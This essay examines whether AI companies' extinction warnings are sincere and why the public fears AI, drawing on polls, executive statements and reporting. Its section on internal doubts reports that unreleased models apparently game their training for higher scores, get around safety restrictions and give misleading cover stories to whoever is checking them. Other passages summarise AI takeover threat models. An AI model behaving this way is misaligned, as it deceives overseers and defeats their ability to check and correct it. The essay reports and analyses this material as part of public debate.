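Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, warned about thinking machines in a 1951 talk in Manchester, when nobody had an AI product to sell. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we would have "to expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* as an earlier version of the idea. In a BBC talk the same year, he called the danger remote but said it could still give us anxiety.

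The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, explained in 1965 how machines might quickly surpass people. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He favoured building it and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on doing so early. According to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected in old age that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

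In 2003 Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience, including people who went on to run AI companies.

Several founders had written about the danger before starting their companies. Shane Legg discussed it in his doctoral thesis in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and others announced OpenAI that December.

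This refutes the claim that the industry made the story up. It is weaker evidence about why executives tell the story now, because a fear that began honestly can later become useful. Altman's case is also less clear than the dates suggest. In 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator and helping to set up OpenAI, he joked in public that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Even before OpenAI had a product, fear of AI was part of its appeal, because presenting itself as the laboratory that would develop AI safely helped it attract donors and researchers.

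### The letter and the statement of 2023

The two best-known joint warnings appeared ten weeks apart. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The people who signed included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

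All three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of more than 350 signatories, which also included Bill Gates and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

The executives signed the text that committed them to nothing, but not the one that would have required a sacrifice. They might have done this out of cynicism, or because they feared extinction but did not trust their rivals to stop. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of sincerity, and those of academics such as Bengio, who signed both, are stronger evidence. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay, describes the public declarations about AI as battles between factions, some worried about the far future and others motivated by revenue or national security. Members of all these factions could sign the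 same declaration.

Hinton did not sign the March letter because he was still working at Google. He later said that he had not wanted to criticise the company or its competitors until he had left.

### People with no product to sell

*Can Humanity Survive AI* recounts that Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the danger. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun and Bengio, who has spent most of his career at a university. Bengio fears that AI systems as capable as people could improve themselves until they amounted to a new and more intelligent species. Humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, mostly by accident, and he thinks AI could do the same to us.

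Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the problem since long before ChatGPT. He and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Soares and Bengio do have something to gain from being heard, since Soares has a book to sell and an institute that depends on donations, and Bengio now raises money for a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI. But the halt Soares wants would prevent any company from building superintelligence to sell.

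Christiano, however, is not independent of the AI companies, though he stresses that he speaks as a private citizen. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he led OpenAI's research on making AI do what people intend and invented the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He later worked on AI safety for the US government and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has also just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he sits on its safety committee.

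Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's Toronto lectures. Christiano began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with goals would run things as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the odds of a takeover in that period at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

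A few days later, on Patel's podcast, he put the risk at about 10% for the next year, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. This is compatible with his coin-flip estimate because he thinks much of the risk comes later and because the earlier estimate assumes that nobody slows down. He also said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. Calling for such a pause would be an odd way to promote OpenAI, and he admitted that few people agree with him.

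These people have also kept warning when opinion was against them. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews from late 2025, published in a set of *MIT Technology Review* articles about correcting AI hype, in which Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others were still worried.

### Giving up money to speak

People who defend the warnings as sincere often point to the financial sacrifices some employees have made to give them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and so gave up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth. He later said in TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* that "a sane civilization" would not go ahead with such technology until it had a better idea of how to keep it safe.

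Kokotajlo may not have lost his shares in the end. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. The company then told former staff that it would not take their vested shares. But Kokotajlo could not have known that when he refused to sign, so what he expected to lose is a better measure of how strongly he felt than what he actually lost.

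The clause counts against the view that staff alarm is free advertising, because OpenAI was threatening the savings of people who might voice that alarm. But the clause covered every kind of criticism, and a company that welcomed claims that its technology is powerful might still object to claims that its managers are reckless.

Other cases are weaker evidence of sincerity. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested, but still has shares in OpenAI. Mills notes that researchers who had resigned from other companies over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares secure. David Karpf, who writes a newsletter about technology and politics, predicted that Coxon would soon have another well-paid job in AI safety.

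### Doubts inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, reports what employees say when they are not speaking for their employers. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be made public safely, and that those models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

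They gave technical reasons. The trial-and-error training that has made models much more capable also makes them better at cheating for a higher score, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Researchers used to check a model by reading the reasoning it wrote out before acting, but the newest models write out less of it, and some have produced a misleading "cover story" for whoever is checking.

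The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful systems for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared they would put profit first.

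Mills describes people inside the companies as more alarmed than the companies are in public, the opposite of what we would expect if the executives did not believe their own warnings. Her sources are anonymous, though, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the thousands who work at or around the two companies. Contented employees also have less reason to talk to a reporter. The claim that a company's best model is too powerful to release flatters the company, although an unreleased model brings in no subscriptions.

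### Lovely's reply to the marketing thesis

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the industry, made one of the fullest replies to the marketing thesis in late 2024. He argued that if talk of extinction sold AI, more technology executives would engage in it, but most heads of the largest companies dismissed the idea. He also found that executives who had given warnings toned them down as their companies grew. By November 2023 Altman was saying that he did not think we would all go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he named was upheaval in the job market. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay in October 2024 about how well things could go. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that they had discussed the subject in private with almost everyone who mattered and found that the concern was usually genuine.

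The change of tone is good evidence that executives did not think fear was helping them in 2024, but weaker evidence that they had been sincere before. They may have learned something reassuring, as Lovely allows, but people who stop warning of an existential danger when the subject becomes awkward may not have been very worried about it. Lovely guesses that Altman meant what he wrote in 2015, but also thinks that OpenAI has gained more from hype than anyone else.

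The pattern also did not last. In late 2026 Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as OpenAI's most important publication in a while. Amodei had warned in September that development was getting too fast to keep safe, and according to Mills he expressed the same view when Anthropic listed its shares. Either the danger had become too obvious to leave out, or investors no longer minded hearing about it.

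In his 2026 book *Obsolete*, Garrison Lovely also answers the complaint that worrying about extinction distracts people from present harms. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he thinks competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability cause both the present harms and the risk of extinction. On his view, rules that held companies responsible for a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide would also help against a system that escapes control. Someone could accept this argument about policy while thinking extinction very unlikely.

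### Sincere people can be wrong

Some of the industry's harshest critics accept that its warnings are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that insiders believe what they say, but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to agree. He argues that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked each other into extreme conclusions. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, likewise describe a subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. They say that people who fear AI and people who promote it both assume that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

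Karpf exaggerates in places. He says these people do not want governments to intervene, but the signatories of the March 2023 letter asked for that, and Christiano hopes governments will slow development. Soares also does not treat superintelligence as inevitable, since he is campaigning to stop it. But Karpf is right that agreement within a close community counts for less than it seems to. If 300 people learned an argument from the same few books and from each other, their signatures are not 300 separate judgements. People who think AI will come to little are also unlikely to apply for a job making it safe, so the staff of an AI laboratory would be more worried than average even if there were nothing to worry about.

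This explanation fits Hinton and Bengio poorly. They came to fear neural networks only after spending decades developing them, and that change of mind took away some of their pride in their own work. That makes their warnings better evidence than warnings from people who entered the field already afraid. But LeCun, who shared their prize and knows the technology as well as they do, thinks the fear is unfounded, so expertise alone does not settle whether the danger is real.

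The employees' knowledge is also distinct from their predictions. Someone who works with an unreleased model can see that it hides its reasoning in tests, and if that person is honest, outsiders have good reason to believe it. But nobody has seen a superintelligence, so employees have no direct evidence about whether one would kill us, although they have more experience with related systems than other people do.

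### What this view predicts

If the warnings are sincere, they should come from people with nothing to sell as well as from executives, and people should keep making them after leaving the industry. Both have been true so far. The warnings should also follow changes in the technology more closely than the companies' need for money, but this is hard to test in 2026 because alarming incidents and rapid progress came in the same months as the share listings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people took Hubinger's support for Coxon as marketing ahead of Anthropic's listing, though Hinton and others had been saying much the same for years.

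If the people giving warnings are sincere, some of their warnings should lose money for them or their employers, and companies that share their concern should sometimes delay or withhold a product that would have sold. An occasional profitable warning would not suggest insincerity, but a record in which every warning was profitable would.

All of this would also be true if the people giving the warnings were sincere but mistaken. Independent testing should help show whether the danger is real. If it is, testers should find deception and attempts to evade control, including in models from companies that play the danger down, and this behavior should become harder to prevent as models improve. If it isn't, the frightening results should turn out to be less serious when examined closely, or ordinary engineering should fix them.

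If public fear persists because the danger is real, people must also be responding to that danger in some way. Polls only partly support this. AI became far more capable between April 2023 and June 2025, yet YouGov found about as many Americans concerned about extinction at the end of that period as at the beginning.

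## The view that the fear comes from jobs, distrust and how people judge new risks

Public fear has not kept pace with AI's abilities, possibly because many people who say AI worries them aren't thinking about AGI. They may fear for people's livelihoods, or distrust the companies and governments that will decide what to do with AI. They may also be reacting as people do to other new dangers, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. People can have any of these concerns without believing that AGI is coming.

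### Fear of losing work

The largest American survey on these fears comes from an AI company, Anthropic (2026). For its Anthropic Public Record series, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Job loss came first, at 64%, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Job loss also came first in every state and among Democrats and Republicans alike.

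The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* cites a chart from Anthropic in which 27% worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation. That item was the closest to a fear of AGI, and it came last.

Anthropic has an interest in some of these results. It sells AI to employers, so it gains if using AI seems to reduce the fear of job loss, and it reports that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI. It had also just put forward its own proposals for regulating AI, and the survey found 71% in favour of government involvement. But it also published the embarrassing finding that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how people develop and use AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

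The method probably affects the numbers more than the sponsor does. Anthropic counted everyone who rated their worry 2 or higher out of 5 as worried, and 2 meant "somewhat worried", so the 64% includes a lot of mild concern. YouGov drew the sample from its opt-in panel, and the stated margin of error of 0.6 percentage points doesn't account for any bias from that.

People give different answers when they aren't choosing from a list. Pew asked people to explain in their own words why they thought AI was or wasn't risky for society, a question Pew's Eileen Yam discussed with 80,000 Hours. Among the 57% who rated the risk as high or very high, 27% wrote about the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 18% about inaccurate information, 17% about loss of control and 9% about jobs. So only about one American adult in 20 rated the risk as high and mentioned jobs unprompted, while nearly one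 in ten did so for loss of control. In Anthropic's survey, jobs ranked above loss of control.

Pew asked about society and Anthropic asked about personal concerns, which may explain part of the difference. "Control" can also mean several things, and one respondent Yam quoted was worried that society would be too slow to regulate AI. *What’s scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a smaller survey from October 2025 whose results fall between the two. It gave 403 Americans a list of 16 possible concerns, and job loss ranked fourth, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Many people worry about jobs once a survey mentions them, but whether jobs are their main worry depends on the questionnaire.

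Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more. If the expectation of job losses were driving general concern about AI, the two should have risen together in each age group.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
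|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Expectations of job losses and concern about AI rose together among adults under 30, who have most of their working lives ahead of them and are more likely to be looking for a first job. Among people aged 50 to 64, however, the expectation of job losses rose slightly while concern fell by nine points. Job fears therefore look like a good explanation of why young people have turned against AI, but they do not seem to explain the older group's attitudes well.

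People also worry more about society than about themselves. In a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.6% put the risk to society in the top two steps of a five-step scale, but only 24.1% put the risk to themselves there (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*). In Travis M.'s study, 43% were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

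People can care about unemployment without expecting to lose their own job, which could help explain this gap. The political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found in the 1970s and 1980s that American voters judged governments more by the state of the national economy than by their own finances. Worry about society also tends to come from what people hear, since nobody can observe the whole labour market directly.

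### One claim, two audiences

Much of what people hear about AI and jobs comes from the companies that sell AI. Employers will pay more for AI that can do a larger share of the work, because wages usually cost far more than software. A company that says its product can replace labour is therefore offering employers a saving, but the employees who would lose those wages can hear the same claim. It can frighten them even if the company never mentions AGI and doesn't mean to frighten anyone.

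Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast of this kind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting what Anthropic's newest models could do. Axios described AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, as able to do people's work far more cheaply. It added that every chief executive it had spoken to was trying to work out when they could replace workers on a large scale. An employee reading the article would have learned that AI might take their job and that their employer was probably considering replacing workers with it.

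Amodei said he wanted to warn people, and he acknowledged the contradiction in building what he was warning about. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from model use, which he admitted was not in his economic interest. This is some evidence that he meant the warning, though an employer can ignore the tax proposal and still remember that AI may soon do a junior analyst's work.

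Dario Amodei's forecast has changed over time, and perhaps with his audience. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, in which he predicted that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. In May he appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at a press briefing on financial services. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei talked there about the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because they found more uses for cheaper power. By the same reasoning, if AI does 90% of a lawyer's work, legal services become cheaper, people buy more of them, and lawyers spend all their time on the remaining 10%.

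Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so it could cause serious disruption before any such adjustment took place. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have softened his tone because new evidence changed his mind, or because the earlier forecast had become politically damaging during Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon.

In June, Amodei repeated the warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He also tried to reassure people who had heard the forecast as a threat. He denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said that Anthropic tries to help its customers do more with the staff they have. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), from the same month, offers a similar assurance, stating that the company is "not seeking job displacement".

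Sitting beside one of the largest employers in American finance, he described workers becoming ten times as productive. He kept the starker claim, that AI would replace workers, for an essay about public policy. If that claim were simply a sales pitch, we would expect him to press it hardest in front of employers. But a tenfold gain in productivity is also a reason to buy AI, and a bank can more easily repeat it to its staff.

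People at his company also differ in what they say publicly about jobs. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. A company determined to sell its product through fear of job loss would be very unlikely to let its own economist publish that.

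### Earlier fears of automation

Workers feared machines long before AI companies made forecasts. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery from 1811, are the most famous example. They often knew the machines well but objected to employers using them to cut wages and avoid hiring skilled workers. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for jobs disappearing faster than people could find new uses for labour.

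The fear returned with the computer. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy said that a major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers. Two years later his successor, Lyndon Johnson, set up a national commission on the subject. By the time it reported in 1966, American unemployment was below 4%.

The companies selling computers in those years mostly tried to calm people. According to histories of AI by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, IBM, then the leading computer maker, found that talk of thinking machines alarmed its customers, and preferred to stress that computers did only what people told them to do. The automation scare of the 1960s happened anyway. The idea that computers only follow instructions has survived, and Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do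 what humans tell them to do".

Fear of automation was already common five years before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* found in 2017 that 72% of Americans were worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs. This was before executives at AI companies were giving interviews about machines taking jobs. The survey question differs from the one behind the 71% who expected fewer jobs in 2026, so the two figures can't show whether the fear has grown. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that most workers were unaware of what was coming. He may have been right that they were unaware of the speed he expected, but the general worry was not new to them.

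Employment as a whole recovered in each of these earlier cases, but many weavers never regained their old wages. Lichtenberg gives the more recent example of cash machines, which did not eliminate bank tellers at first, although the number of tellers fell sharply over two decades. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, while AI companies say they are building something that could replace most of them. If they succeed, past recoveries will be poor evidence that the present fear is a false alarm. People who doubt that the companies will succeed have less reason to worry, but they may still fear a lasting loss of income like the one many weavers suffered.

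### Distrust, and the votes against data centres

In Anthropic's survey, 20% of people trusted the federal government to decide how AI develops, slightly more than trusted AI companies, while 43% trusted independent experts. Yet most respondents wanted the government involved, and when asked what would make AI benefit humanity, they most often chose legal liability for AI companies. They seem to want rules even from a government they don't trust, perhaps because they trust the companies less.

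Distrust can make people afraid of a technology even if they don't believe the boldest claims about it. Employers can monitor staff and governments can track dissidents with AI that is less intelligent than a person. This would explain why scams and authoritarian control ranked so high in Travis M.'s study, and why Anthropic found that Americans were generally more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI acting against its makers' intentions.

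Data centres give people something nearby to vote against. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution. Most of these measures presumably came from places where residents were already fighting a project, so the results don't measure national opinion.

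Five months earlier, Amodei had written that AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices they cause, but that he saw hostility to data centres as largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". This may be true of some voters. It is also a convenient view for a company that needs data centres, because it suggests that complaints about water and air are really about something else.

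The 2026 Annenberg polls give some reason to doubt him, because opposition to new data centres nearby jumped while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. If anxiety about AI were causing the opposition, we would expect that anxiety to have risen too. Anxiety about the economy in particular could have grown without changing people's answers to the broader question, but the simpler explanation is that people object to higher bills and noise. Residents have fought power stations and motorways for similar reasons.

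### Why the same claims frighten some countries more than others

AI companies make the same claims worldwide, but people react very differently from country to country. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited about products that use AI, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds that Americans are among the most pessimistic about jobs and online disinformation, and are the most likely of all to think AI will damage their country's economy. People in Canada, Australia and Britain are also among the more nervous.

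The resemblance between the English-speaking countries may not support the view that company talk is responsible, even though their people can follow American executives without a translator. Many people in Singapore and the Philippines also follow the news in English, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes their region, Southeast Asia, as consistently the most optimistic about AI. If hearing the claims were enough to frighten people, Southeast Asians who read English should be more worried than the region's reputation suggests.

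Fear of losing one's own job is no better an explanation. Ipsos found that American workers were less likely than people worldwide to expect AI to replace them in their own jobs, even though Americans were more pessimistic about the job market as a whole. Elsewhere, more people expect AI to take over their work but fewer seem upset about it, perhaps because they expect to find something better.

Similarly, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, on an earlier survey of 30 countries, reports that excitement about AI seemed to go with a country's economic outlook. People whose country has grown richer for most of their lives have reason to expect new technology to make it richer still. Ipsos attributes American negativity to widespread distrust and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". People who believe that will expect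 AI's profits, however large, to go to its owners. According to Stanford HAI, people in Southeast Asia are also the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI.

The countries compared differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't establish that trust or growth causes the optimism. Ipsos also surveys people online, and in poorer countries the people it reaches tend to be more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. The gap also shrinks or changes depending on the question. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found more people concerned than excited across 25 countries, whereas Gallup found more positive than negative feeling in most of the countries it polled. Still, the regional pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightening statements by AI companies produce the same fear wherever people hear them.

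### Dread and the unknown

A psychological explanation starts from the fact that people do not judge dangers by how many deaths they cause. In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. Only the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year.

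The others ranked nuclear power first even though they estimated that it killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They did so partly because they thought a disastrous year could kill a great many.

Slovic explained the pattern in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary, and found two main groups of qualities that tended to occur together. The first, which Slovic called dread, combined a feeling that people cannot control the hazard with the possibility of catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, the unknown, described hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more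 strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

AI appears to have most of these qualities. Nobody can see it working, its makers say they don't fully understand it, and a few companies could profit from a risk that everyone else would share. It is also hard to avoid. Yam pointed out that people choose to have a phone but often encounter AI without knowing it. In one Pew survey, 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 45.4% agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse, but 69.5% expected harmful unintended consequences. Many respondents must therefore have expected AI both to improve life and to cause unintended harm.

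But dread is probably not the main source of the fear. If it were, a rogue AI that destroys civilisation should be near the top of Anthropic's list, since few dangers are as catastrophic or as hard to control, but it came last. The leading fears were familiar ones, which Anthropic notes people also had about earlier technologies such as automation, smartphones and social media. Dread might still explain why the 27% worry about a disaster that has never happened, but it does little to explain why twice as many people worry about their jobs.

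Slovic's comparison of people's fears with death counts also works less well for AI than for nuclear power. By the late 1970s experts had decades of records on how many people reactors and cars had killed. There is no such record for AI more capable than people, so even if dread increases the fear, we can't tell whether people fear it too much or too little. Slovic argued that the public was taking account of things a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether people had agreed to run the risk, so he didn't think that experts were right and everyone else was wrong. Someone who resents a company for risking other people's lives may still judge the odds correctly.

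Survey results are mixed on the simpler explanation that people fear AI because they haven't used it. In the 2023 YouGov poll, frequent users were more worried about AI ending humanity than people who had never tried it. But in Anthropic's survey two years later, the 6% of respondents who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm listed, including the destruction of civilisation.

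Neither result shows how using AI affects people's views of it. Age may partly explain the 2023 result. The heavy users in late 2025 were an unusual group, and Anthropic itself thinks their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. People who dislike AI are also likely to avoid it, which would make users less worried than non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind.

Changes over time are a better test of whether lack of experience explains the fear. Far more people use AI than in 2023, but Pew's measure of concern has not fallen. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, and their concern has risen faster than any other age group's. In Travis M.'s study, how much people said they knew about AI did not predict how worried they were, although only one of the 403 claimed to know nothing about it, so the study provides little evidence about people that uninformed. Lack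 of experience explains very little of the fear that remains. But Slovic meant more by the unknown than lack of experience. Someone can use a chatbot every day and have no idea what AI will do to their profession in ten years, and the people who built it may not know either.

### How news enlarges a risk

Few people have seen AI take a job, and nobody has seen a superintelligence, so most of what people believe about either comes from others. In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson, with Slovic and other colleagues, proposed a theory called social amplification to explain how such secondhand information changes people's response to a risk. The process begins with an event or a report. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and officials pass on some parts of it, leave out others and add their own interpretations. People respond to the version that reaches them, and their responses have consequences,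 such as new laws or lost sales, which then become news. The process can also make people ignore a serious risk.

The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, but Slovic argued that it did enormous damage to the industry because people took it as a sign that nuclear power was not under control.

Something similar happened to Amodei's forecast about jobs. Axios titled its 2025 article "A white-collar bloodbath", but none of its quotations from him include the word "bloodbath". A year later, Lichtenberg wrote of Amodei's repeated warnings of "an imminent white-collar bloodbath", as if the word were his. The prediction also reached politics. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, told Axios that job losses from AI would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

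Headlines can also draw attention to one of several possibilities. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reported on three levels of disruption that Anthropic had outlined for the American job market, but the headline gave a single figure and a period of four years. The word "could" is accurate, but readers can easily miss it beside "wipe out one in five".

In these cases an AI company supplied the original forecast, and journalists made it more memorable. Social amplification is therefore compatible with the view that companies feed the fear, but it doesn't require them to do so on purpose.

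It is harder to show that coverage makes people more afraid. Eom and colleagues found that 60% of people who closely followed news about the politics and ethics of new technology supported industry funding for AI research, compared with an average of 52%. These people may have been better educated, which is also associated with support, or the coverage may have been more favourable than critics assume. The public doesn't generally think people exaggerate AI, either. Yam told 80,000 Hours that 36% of Americans thought people were describing AI about right and another 36% thought they were making too little of it.

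Fiction may have shaped how people respond to news about AI. Yam said that when Pew asked people to explain their views of AI's risks, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films from 1984 and 1968 in which machines turn on people. She could not remember any film that portrayed smartphones as a similar threat. These stories may explain why some people picture a machine out of control when a pollster asks about AI, even if they have never heard of Amodei or Hinton. But the films were famous decades before ChatGPT, so they can't explain why concern jumped between 2022 and 2023.

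## Whether frightening talk pays the companies

Even if most public fear has other sources, AI companies might profit from adding to it. If they warned for profit, the companies most in need of money would warn the most, especially while raising it, and any company would stop once its warnings cost more than they brought in. This became easier to check in 2026, when Anthropic first offered its shares to the public and had to describe the dangers of its products in a document that investors can sue over.

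### Who warns and who doesn't

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all warned of grave danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that our institutions were mature enough to wield it. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (New Republic, May 2026) reports that his co-founder Jack Clark expects that by the end of 2028 an AI system will probably be able to build a better version of itself without help. *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reports that in September Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for companies to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change.

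Leaders of other companies find such frightening talk tiresome. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". Arthur Mensch, head of the French laboratory Mistral, told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that talk of AGI was "about creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, said at a Paris conference that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says.

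The laboratories that warn about AI's dangers have raised a lot of money. By September 2026 Anthropic had collected more than $130 billion from investors and OpenAI more than $180 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By comparison, Facebook had raised $2.4 billion when it listed its shares in 2012, and Uber roughly $20 billion before its listing. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a large sum for a European start-up but a small one next to OpenAI's total.

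But the companies differ in much more than what they say about doom. Google DeepMind warns of the danger even though its parent company can fund itself from advertising. Meta also makes its money from advertising, and Nvidia from chip sales, so neither has to persuade investors that AI will transform everything. Mistral does need investors and still dismisses the danger, but it also has far fewer customers than OpenAI. A likelier reason why warnings and money go together is that people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more inclined both to fear it and to ask for $100 billion to build it. Warnings and fundraising would then appear in the same companies even if no investor cared about the warnings.

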